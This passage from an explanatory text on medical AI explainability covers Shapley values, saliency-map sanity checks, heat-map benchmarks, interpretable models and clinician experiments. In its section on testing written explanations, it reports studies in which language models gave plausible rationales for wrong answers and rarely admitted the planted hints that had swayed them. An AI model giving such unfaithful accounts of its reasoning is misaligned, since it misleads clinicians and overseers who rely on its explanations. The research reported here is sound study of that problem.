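A feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs, which is difficult when the inputs interact. Many programs use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. These programs treat the inputs as the players and the predicted risk as the winnings.

A hypothetical sepsis model has two inputs, lactate and blood pressure. It predicts a 10 per cent risk for a patient with neither raised lactate nor low blood pressure, 20 per cent with raised lactate alone, 16 per cent with low blood pressure alone and 40 per cent with both. Having both findings therefore raises the predicted risk by 30 percentage points. Lactate accounts for 10 of those points if it enters the calculation first, but 24 if blood pressure does.

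| Order | Points for lactate | Points for blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then blood pressure | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Blood pressure, then lactate | 40 − 16 = 24 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17 | 13 |

The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so lactate receives 17 points and blood pressure 13, which add up to the full 30. For n inputs, the value of input i is

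φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs through every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 possible sets, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the values or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

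If the lactate were normal, the predicted risk would fall from 40 to 16 per cent, a drop of 24 points, but a doctor who sees "lactate, 17 points" could easily assume a drop of 17. The two findings together add 14 points more than the sum of their separate effects (30 − 10 − 6), and the Shapley value assigns half of that extra risk to each. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, complains more generally that such rankings leave out how the variables interacted.

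The numbers also depend on the patient chosen for comparison. If the developers compared her patient with someone who already had raised lactate, the starting risk would be 20 per cent, lactate would receive 0 points and blood pressure 20. Both lists are correct, but they use different comparisons, and if the screen shows only the points, the doctor cannot tell which comparison the developers chose. In real programs, developers must also choose how to replace a missing input, because most models cannot run without it. The software often fills the gap with values from other patients, which may create combinations that no patient would have.

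Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes the model, not the cause of the patient's illness. Suppose a leak in the bowel has caused both the raised lactate and the low blood pressure. The leak gets no points because it was never an input. If a nurse gives a drug that raises the blood pressure, the model's prediction falls from 40 to 20 per cent even though the bowel is still leaking. Afroogh and colleagues likewise define an explanation in this field as usually concerning how a model works, not how the world works. A doctor who reads "lactate, 17 points" as a reason to treat the lactate has mistaken an explanation of the prediction for an explanation of the illness.

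### Does the explanation depend on the model?

A faithful explanation should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests, based on this principle, that any explanation method ought to pass.

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing the network had learned remained. At each stage they made new heat maps and compared them with the originals. The largest network, an image classifier, went through 17 stages. In the other test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network on them. It memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95 per cent accuracy on its training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces nearly the same maps for this network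 as for one trained on the true labels, it cannot be explaining what the network learned about the link between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point about CT scans. An explanation that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random did not explain the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Their maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. Other methods gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the Integrated Gradients map still showed a recognisable outline of the bird in a test photograph, although the signs of the values (whether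 a pixel counted for or against the label) were scrambled. Someone judging the map by eye would have accepted it even though the network could no longer recognise birds.

The maps can look sensible because they contain so much of the original picture. Adebayo and colleagues found that they strikingly resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp boundaries without a trained model. They explained the resemblance using a one-layer network, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which units are active around it. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a smooth area and changes at a boundary, so outlines appear even when the weights are random. On a chest X-ray, the ribs, heart border and diaphragm would stand out in the same way, and radiologists expect to look there.

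These tests have weaknesses too. Passing depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. On one standard measure of image structure, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed. Passing also shows only that a map responds to the network's weights, which it can do while still misrepresenting them. The outcome also depends on the task, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). In its experiments, each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. A faithful method should highlight a different object for each network. Guided Backpropagation did, so it passed this modified check.

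A single bird on a plain background may therefore have been an unfair test, since there was little else in the picture to highlight. Chest X-rays show many structures at once, so methods need to be tested on them directly. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested heat maps on two large public radiology collections and concluded that using them in medicine needs additional scrutiny. They advise developers who want to show where an abnormality is to train a detection or segmentation model, which learns from images where experts have marked the location.

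*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) extended this kind of audit to X-rays of the arm and shoulder. It tested whether the maps found the abnormality, changed when researchers randomised the network's weights, stayed similar when the same network was retrained, and stayed similar across different types of network. No method met all four criteria. The last is a debatable test of faithfulness, because two networks may reach the same diagnosis from different parts of an image, in which case faithful maps should differ. But if the highlighted area moved after a hospital updated its software, a radiologist would still want to know why.

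Another test leaves the model alone and alters the image. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues made small changes to chest X-rays and measured how closely changes in the maps followed changes in the predictions. The popular methods scored poorly. With a prototype of a commercial product, the researchers lowered the model's AUROC by 8.6 per cent without affecting its heat map. (AUROC is a measure of performance that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of sick from healthy patients.) Experts trying to identify the altered X-rays were right less than 44.8 per cent of the time. The results show that a model can become less accurate while the X-ray and heat map still look normal to a radiologist. They don't show how often maps go wrong on ordinary images, because the researchers altered these images deliberately.

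### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Clinicians tend to judge a saliency map by whether it marks the place where they see disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022) used two measures to test this for seven methods and ten findings. Two radiologists outlined every finding on a test set of 668 X-rays as the reference. A separate group of radiologists then marked the same images to provide a human score for comparison with the maps.

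One measure was overlap, the area that both the map and the reference outline cover divided by the area that either covers. If the reference outline covers 100 small squares, the map covers 200, and they share 60, the overlap is 60/240, or 0.25. The other measure was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's hottest point falls inside the reference outline. A map can have low overlap and still count as a hit. In one example, the overlap was only 0.078, but the hottest point was inside the outline. Even the radiologists' overlap with the reference averaged no more than 0.72 for any finding, because experts draw the edge of a hazy shadow in different places.

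Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven but was still well behind the radiologists. In the version of the paper posted in July 2022, its hit rate was on average 29.4 per cent lower than theirs. The gap was widest for small or irregular findings, as one would expect from the coarse grid. But Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung).

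The model's maps could be poor even when its predictions were good. It detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map fell on the device in only 36 per cent of cases. The maps tended to be better when the model was more confident, though the correlation across all findings was weak (0.285). Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use with confident positive predictions, which is of little use to a doctor who wants help with an uncertain one.

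Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *MedicalPatchNet* with a newer network and the same X-rays. The table gives their reported hit rates for Grad-CAM next to the radiologists' earlier scores.

| Finding | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| Consolidation | 0.516 | 0.510 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) | 0.308 | 0.718 |
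| Support devices | 0.272 | 0.933 |
| Lung lesion | 0.216 | 0.850 |
| Pneumothorax (air around a lung) | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| Average of all ten findings | 0.376 | 0.814 |

Two later variants of the method, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, averaged 0.325 and 0.303. Wienholt and colleagues' own design, a network built so that its map is part of its calculation, reached 0.485. The test set had so few pneumothorax cases that Grad-CAM's true rate for them could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Overall, though, the results show that in 2026 a standard heat map on a good network still missed the disease more than half the time.

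Most benchmarks score the maps only where the model has correctly found a disease. When Wienholt and colleagues also counted false alarms and missed cases, Grad-CAM's average overlap fell from 0.227 to 0.052. Much of that fall occurs because a map of a disease that isn't there has an overlap of zero by definition. The result is still a useful reminder that Grad-CAM will usually colour some part of the chest red even when the model raises a false alarm, which is when a doctor most needs a reason to doubt the advice.

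### A misplaced map can be the faithful one

A low score in these benchmarks can result from a bad model, a bad heat-map method, or both. Saporta and colleagues imagine one model that relies on the diseased area and another that relies on something irrelevant, each paired with a method that may or may not correctly show which area the model used. A radiologist who sees a heat map highlighting the wrong place cannot tell whether the model or the method is at fault. If she rejects the model's advice because of the map, she may be catching a real fault in the model or rejecting a sound diagnosis because the map is wrong. Saporta and colleagues call the second possibility their nightmare scenario.

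Wienholt and colleagues argue that a heat map should not be judged by how accurately it locates fractures if the aim is to explain the model. They imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a fracture carries the letter R, the marker for the patient's right side, and every image without one carries an L. A network trained on these images learns to use the letter and ignore the bones. A heat map that correctly showed what the network used would highlight the letter every time and score zero for finding fractures. A method that coloured bones at random would sometimes land on a fracture and score higher. Radiologists would probably also prefer the random method, because they look at bones themselves.

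The example resembles real cases. Wienholt and colleagues cite work by Zech and colleagues, whose network sometimes used such side markers to detect pneumonia, and by DeGrave and colleagues, who found that networks for COVID-19 relied on the markers or on the borders of the image. In their own study, the network wrongly reported a pneumothorax on one X-ray, and all four kinds of heat map they tried highlighted the patient's chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so the network had learned to associate the tube with the disease. The maps correctly showed that the network was relying on the wrong part of the image, which would have given a radiologist who saw one an excellent reason to dismiss the diagnosis.

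Faithfulness and plausibility differ most clearly in these tests. The benchmark gives higher scores to maps that agree with an expert, so it comes close to measuring plausibility. The randomisation tests measure one necessary part of faithfulness, but not whether a map would convince anyone. A hospital that chose its software on the benchmark alone might get the maps that best conceal a model's use of a shortcut.

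Even when a heat map marks the right place, it does not show what the model detected there. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose system gives a lung nodule an 87 per cent chance of being malignant and highlights it in a heat map. When the patient asks what the result is based on, the radiologist has no answer. The model may have responded to the nodule's ragged edge, its size, calcium inside it (which often points to a benign nodule) or a blood vessel behind it. Any of these would produce a red patch in the same place.

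The doctor could have objected to the red patch if it had appeared over Mrs Hale's shoulder. Because it appeared over the base of the right lung, she can easily supply the missing reason herself. She sees some haziness there, thinks of pneumonia and assumes that the model responded to the same thing, when it may have responded to the edge of a drain. With some methods, almost the same patch could accompany "pneumonia" or "collapsed lung". Selvaraju and colleagues found that for a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

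Building the map into the network does not remove this difficulty. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that their design shows which square of the image contributed to a diagnosis, but not how the network processes the contents of that square. Finding out what the network relied on within a square would take a different test, such as editing the X-ray to remove the drain but keep the haziness, and seeing whether the score falls.

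### Testing written explanations

A written explanation seems to solve this problem because it can name the ragged edge or the drain, but it can also be wrong about the model in ways that a picture cannot. How to test the explanation depends on whether the language model is describing another program's output or its own.

The language model that wrote Mrs Hale's paragraph was describing another program's output. It had no information about the network's calculation beyond what the hospital's software passed to it, perhaps a list of Shapley values. Engineers can compare the paragraph with that list. If lactate received 17 points and blood pressure 13, a sentence that attributes the alert mainly to blood pressure is unfaithful. So is a sentence about a bowel leak, which appeared in neither the list nor the network. If the list itself is misleading, the paragraph will repeat the mistake.

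Afroogh and colleagues use the term "self-explanation" for the justification a language model gives after answering a medical question. Researchers have no separate list to compare it with, so they test the model by changing one thing and observing what follows. They have three main ways of doing this.

Researchers can test whether an explanation reflects what led to an answer by planting a hint and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues steered models towards wrong answers, either by giving them sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A or by adding a remark in which the user suggested an answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, the user's suggestion lowered one model's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, while the option A pattern caused smaller drops. The models'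 explanations gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the hint. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar test on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent. These were general questions, and newer models have since replaced both systems. In a hospital, a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis could act as the same kind of hint.

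Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error, then making the model finish from there. If the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, the text did not produce it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2023 and found that on some tasks the models depended heavily on what they had written, and on others hardly at all.

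Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the facts of the case. Doctors want to know which findings the answer rested on, and this test comes closest to showing that. Suppose a language model gives sepsis as a patient's probable diagnosis and lists her lactate and breathing rate as reasons. Researchers rewrite the case many times, changing one fact at a time, and record how much the answer changes and how often that fact appears in the rationale.

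| Fact changed | Change in the probability of answering "sepsis" | Rationales that cite the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 5 points | 95% |
| Breathing rate | 4 points | 90% |
| Age | 30 points | 10% |

In this invented result, the rationale would satisfy an examiner, but the patient's age had the most influence on the answer. Katie Matton and colleagues used a method of this type in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), with a second language model rewriting the questions. On medical exam questions, they found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

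Changing one fact at a time can make a truthful rationale look unfaithful. If either a high lactate or fast breathing is enough for the model to answer "sepsis", changing only one of them won't change the answer. Researchers would have to change both together. This is the same problem of combined effects that Shapley values try to handle, and the number of rewritten cases grows just as quickly.

Checking a rationale for medical mistakes is easier than testing whether it is faithful, and people sometimes treat the check as a test of faithfulness. Ankolekar, for instance, cites a 2024 study by Qiao Jin and colleagues, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, to support a warning about unfaithful explanations. The study tested a version of GPT-4 on picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the correct diagnosis in 81.6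 per cent of cases, compared with 77.8 per cent for physicians. In 35.5 per cent of the cases it got right, its rationale contained a flaw, most often a misdescription of the image.

That finding matters to anyone who relies on the text, but it doesn't show whether the rationales reflect how the model reached its answers. The model may have misread the picture and reached the right answer by luck, in which case the flawed rationale was an accurate report. Or it may have recognised the disease from the written part of the quiz and generated a description of the picture afterwards. A rationale with no medical errors could also have had nothing to do with the answer. Expert reviewers can catch false statements about the patient, but testing whether a rationale reflects how the model reached its answer requires an experiment.

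None of these audits recorded what clinicians did with an explanation. Saporta and colleagues worry that misplaced heat maps could strengthen automation bias or make doctors distrust a model that is right. A hit rate of 0.376 is compatible with either effect, or with radiologists never looking at the map. Zhang and colleagues asked experts to spot altered X-rays, but not to make a diagnosis. Doctors may not read a faithful explanation, and they may still find the leak if an unfaithful one prompts them to examine the patient again.

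## Models built to be readable

Intrinsically interpretable models do not need the faithfulness tests that post-hoc explanations need. Mrs Hale's score sheet was a very simple example of such a model. Developers can also build more flexible models that a person can still follow, at least for tables of patient data. For images and brain recordings, they can usually make only part of the calculation readable.

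### Adding up curves

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the values it reads from the curves. For an outcome such as death, the total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where p is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline and each f is the curve for one input. Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A curve can be more realistic. For body temperature, it might stay flat between 36 and 40 °C and then climb steeply.

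Suppose a model of this kind predicts each pneumonia patient's risk of dying, and the hospital admits anyone whose risk is above 20 per cent. One patient, Mr Ellis, is 74 and has asthma.

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a risk of about 10%) | −2.2 |
| Age 74 | +0.3 |
| Fast breathing | +0.5 |
| Raised urea in the blood | +0.3 |
| Temperature 38.5 °C | −0.2 |
| Asthma | −0.4 |
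| Total | −1.7 |

A total of −1.7 gives a risk of 1/(1 + e^1.7), or about 15 per cent, so the hospital would send the patient home. If the developers remove the asthma term, the total rises to −1.3 and the risk to about 21 per cent, and the hospital would admit him.

The same term can change the risk by very different amounts, depending on the patient's total. Removing the −0.4 term raises Mr Ellis's risk by six percentage points, but it would raise the risk of a patient whose total was −5.0 only from 0.7 to 1.0 per cent. A doctor who reads the terms without converting the total to a risk can easily misjudge how much a term matters.

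Adding single curves also leaves out interactions, so some additive models include terms for pairs of inputs. In the earlier sepsis example, raised lactate and low blood pressure together gave a risk of 40 per cent, but adding their separate effects on the log-odds scale would give only 30 per cent. A pair term of 0.44 makes up the difference. The doctor can see this term on its own, whereas Shapley values divide the joint effect between the two inputs.

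### The asthma term

Mr Ellis's asthma term has a real precedent. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested machine learning for deciding which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. Neural networks were the most accurate models, reaching an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that produced readable if-then rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

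The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the pattern to decide whom to admit, it would have sent home people who needed that treatment to survive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have fixed this fault, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma input, but they abandoned the networks because they could not find out what else might be wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, where anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

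About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The model had 46 curves for single features and 10 terms for pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The original project's researchers had not noticed the lung disease or chest pain patterns.

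Caruana and colleagues show how an expert could delete or redraw such a term, but they do not report that any treating doctors did so, or that a hospital used the corrected model. The case is good evidence that a readable model can help developers and their medical advisers find a dangerous fault before patients are exposed to it. It is weaker evidence that the model would help a treating doctor, who sees one patient's total and may have no authority to edit the model.

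Deleting the term is also only a partial fix, because it gives asthmatic patients no added risk, although their risk without hospital care is much higher than average. An expert could make the term positive instead, but would have little data for choosing its size, because so few asthmatic patients in the records went without intensive treatment. If developers removed asthma and retrained the model, it might learn part of the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing.

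### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to black boxes. She also made the logical argument against post-hoc explanations that Afroogh and colleagues later used.

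Rudin's other arguments are more practical. One is that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple approximation of it that depended on race, and accused the program of racial bias. She replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A hospital could make the same mistake if it approximated a pneumonia model and concluded that wheezing lowered the predicted risk, when the model had used asthma.

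Rudin also argues that people need to combine a risk score with facts the model lacks. She says that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not know this. Dr Parker had the same difficulty with PE-TER, because she did not know whether it took account of the patient's earlier bleeding. With an additive model, she could look for a bleeding term, and if there was none, she would know that her objection was based on information the model lacked.

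Complicated models also give staff more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, and the errors are independent, 73 per cent of forms will have at least one. Someone who suspects a fault in a black box that comes with an explanation has to investigate both the model and the explanation.

Rudin says she has never met a high-stakes application that required a complete black box, though she does not claim that every problem has a readable solution. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also questions whether a black box is ever necessary, and says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Rudin suggests that money is part of the reason. COMPAS is about as accurate as three rules based on age and past crimes, but a company would struggle to charge for rules that anyone can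 copy.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that a model can be readable without being less accurate, particularly when it uses tables of meaningful measurements such as age or blood pressure. She calls the opposite view, which many researchers hold, a myth. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Her team gained more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and starting again.

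The pneumonia results mostly support her. The additive model with pair terms reached an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to read. In a second test, which used almost 4,000 inputs to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model scored 0.783 and the best unreadable method 0.784. Caruana and colleagues did not include a neural network in these comparisons, but a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, states that the additive model matched the best networks from the 1990s. Plain logistic regression lost a good deal of accuracy on the pneumonia records, as the earlier gap between 0.77 and 0.86 shows, so the choice of readable method matters.

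Accuracy on past records is also a poor guide to safety in cases like asthma. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the asthma term would probably make the model look more accurate. Removing the term could lower the score but make the model safer to use for admissions. Anyone relying only on validation against existing records could therefore choose the more dangerous model. A trial in which the model influenced admissions might expose the fault, but it would put patients at risk.

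### Misreading a readable model

A doctor can follow every step of a calculation and still misunderstand what it means. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves describe correlations, though it is tempting to read them as causes. Someone who didn't know about the intensive care given to patients with asthma could have concluded from the asthma term that asthma protects the lungs.

The records can also be misleading. For 91 per cent of the pneumonia patients, the heart rate was entered as zero because nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The model's curve still covered that range, so a doctor who looked up a heart rate of 90 would find a number that wasn't based on any patients recorded at that rate.

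Size is another obstacle. Rudin notes that people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues sorted them for each patient and displayed the six that added most to the risk. One patient with a 93 per cent predicted risk had been admitted 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. The six terms are exact, but the doctor does not see the thousands of small contributions that together might outweigh them.

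Doctors may also trust a readable model too much. Mrs Hale's doctor can check that the points add up to 6, but the addition doesn't show whether lactate deserved 2 points or whether the chart suits patients who have just had surgery. After checking the sum, the doctor might feel that she has checked the prediction. To find out how often this happens, experimenters would have to give doctors the same wrong advice from a readable and an unreadable model.

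### Concepts and prototypes

Additive models suit tabular data, but no doctor could read a separate curve for each pixel of a photograph. Image models therefore need a different kind of readable step.

A concept-based model, also called a concept bottleneck, estimates whether certain named features are present, then calculates the diagnosis from them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications*, 2024) describes one that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Fourteen dermatologists had marked features such as grey patterns and white lines on 3,611 training images. The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two features from a list of melanoma signs. If it reports grey patterns and white lines, and the dermatologist decides that the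 white lines are only a reflection, she can cross them off and see that the diagnosis no longer follows, which a heat map over the same spot would not let her do.

A prototype-based model compares each new case with stored examples. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents one for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. The model sorts recordings from intensive care into seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns and a category for everything else.

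1. A neural network converts a 50-second recording into a list of 1,275 numbers.
2. The model compares this list with the lists for 45 prototypes, each of them a real recording from an earlier patient. Thirty are typical of one category and 15 fall between two.
3. It calculates each similarity as 64 × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists, so identical lists score 64 and unrelated ones 0.
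4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight for each category and adds up the results. Similarity to a seizure prototype, for example, normally raises the score for seizure and lowers the others.
5. It converts the scores into probabilities and shows the user the closest prototypes.

The comparison with past cases is therefore part of the calculation. But Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians still have to infer what makes two recordings count as similar, such as the height of the waves or the distance between peaks. Concept-based models have a similar gap because the dermatologist learns that the network detected grey patterns, but not how it did so. In both designs a person can read the last steps, but the network before them is as opaque as any other.

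Developers can restrict what that network uses. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes a prototype-based model that excludes everything outside the border of the skin lesion, such as a ruler in the photograph, and reports that it outperformed uninterpretable models. Barnett and colleagues' model also outperformed an earlier black box, with an average AUROC of 0.91 against 0.89. However, their model began with that black box's trained weights, and it combined five 10-second stretches of EEG, whereas the older network was designed for one. The comparison shows that adding a readable final stage need not reduce accuracy, but the improvement may have come from the longer recording.

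### Three experiments with clinicians

Barnett and colleagues tested their system with medical staff, and Chanda's group ran two experiments on melanoma. The second, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024), used eye tracking and appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. For melanoma, the table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that participants identified correctly.

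| Study | Participants | Conditions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues, EEG | 8 medical staff, none of them EEG experts | No AI; AI with prototypes | 47%; 71% |
| Chanda and colleagues, trust and confidence | 116 clinicians | No AI; AI diagnosis alone; AI diagnosis with explanation | 66.2%; 72.3%; 73.2% |
| Chanda and colleagues, eye tracking | 76 dermatologists | AI diagnosis alone; AI diagnosis with explanation | 79.9%; 82.7% |

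The EEG result is the most striking, but it provides the least evidence about explanations. Each participant classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without, in varying order. All eight did better with the AI, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. But the screen showed a bar chart of the model's probabilities as well as a prototype, and nobody saw the probabilities alone, so the participants might have done just as well by choosing the class with the highest probability.

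The participants also outperformed people who had used a similar black box in a previous study, according to a Duke University press report carried by Medical Xpress (2024). Differences in participants or recordings between the two studies could explain this. The researchers chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, so wrong advice was probably rarer than it would be on a ward. They did not report how often participants followed wrong advice. One participant said the AI seemed worst at finding comparable EEGs, which were meant to explain its answer.

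The melanoma experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the explanation, because participants saw the AI's diagnosis first on its own and later with an explanation. In the trust and confidence study, the diagnosis alone raised accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). Yet, as critics of explanations feared, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses still rose by 12 per cent, and their trust in the AI's rose by 18 per cent.

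Clinicians' agreement with the AI rose from 77.1 to 79.5 per cent overall. When the AI was wrong, it rose from 63.0 to 67.9 per cent. The second increase was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11. The last phase also displayed the model's confidence, so the written features and marked regions may not have caused all of these changes. Clinicians trusted the AI as much when it reported low confidence as when it reported high confidence.

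In the eye-tracking study, each dermatologist diagnosed images of 8 melanomas and 8 moles with the AI's diagnosis alone, and at least two weeks later diagnosed the same images with explanations added. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, or slightly less than half an image per person. The explained version always came second, so practice or greater care could account for some of the gain. Some may also have come from agreeing with the AI more often, since the AI was probably more accurate than the dermatologists. In the cases with eye-tracking data, agreement rose from 85.5 per cent without explanations to 87.4 per cent with them.

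The dermatologists' gaze paused on the screen more often when the AI explained its diagnosis. When they agreed with the diagnosis, they averaged 16.7 pauses per image with explanations and 14.2 without. When they disagreed, they averaged 22.7 with explanations and 19.6 without. But the explained version also put more on the screen, and Chanda and colleagues note that eye tracking cannot show why a person looked at something.

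They offer several reasons why only the second study found a significant gain in accuracy. Participants in the first study also had to rate their confidence and trust, which may have distracted them. The second study used a better classifier, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5 per cent compared with 81 per cent in the first. Its system also showed only the feature it was most confident about, while the first system listed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones. These reasons are plausible, but the two results may not conflict. A rough calculation from the P values gives a range for the true gain of −1 to 3 points in the first study and 0.6 to 5 points in the second, and these ranges overlap considerably.

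### Were the melanoma explanations part of the calculation?

The first melanoma system diagnoses melanoma by counting the melanoma signs it finds, so those signs determine the diagnosis. But under the rule that Chanda and colleagues give, the system classifies a lesion as a mole whenever it finds fewer than two melanoma signs, so the mole features it lists do not affect the decision. The most common mole feature was "melanoma simulator", a label that one dermatologist had given to most of the moles in the training data. Many participants disagreed with this label.

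The second system has two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the features. The dermatologist reads on the screen that the AI predicted melanoma "because of" a feature, but deleting the feature list would no longer change the diagnosis. The two outputs share most of the network, so they may well be related, but only the kind of test that engineers use for post-hoc explanations could show how closely. The system is therefore not intrinsically interpretable in the full sense.

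Chanda and colleagues gave the network a separate output for the diagnosis to improve accuracy. The first system could learn only from images that dermatologists had annotated, and it did not perform well enough on new images. The redesigned network could also learn from images without annotations. In their earlier paper, they had claimed to refute the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, since the first system scored 81 per cent and a standard network 80. The redesign suggests that interpretability did reduce accuracy, though the reduction arose from a shortage of annotated images and might disappear with more of them. The redesign also means that the only significant gain in accuracy from adding an explanation came from the system whose stated reasons did not have to match its calculation.

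## Experiments with heat maps and feature lists

To learn how an explanation affects clinicians' decisions, researchers have to show the same advice with and without the explanation. If they compare explained advice with no advice, any difference may come from the advice itself. Some of the advice also has to be wrong, because an explanation that merely makes clinicians agree more often will raise their accuracy whenever the model is right. Ideally, researchers randomly assign who sees the explanation.

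A helpful explanation should make clinicians follow right advice more often, wrong advice less often, or both. If A is the share of cases in which they follow the advice, the improvement in their ability to tell right advice from wrong is

(A_right, with − A_right, without) − (A_wrong, with − A_wrong, without).

For the invented experiment with 200 sepsis cases, this gives (90 − 77.5) − (75 − 25) = −37.5 points, so the explanation made the doctors much worse at telling good advice from bad. The main experiments with real clinicians report accuracy or doses instead of these four rates, but some can still show whether an explanation reduces the damage from wrong advice.

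### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

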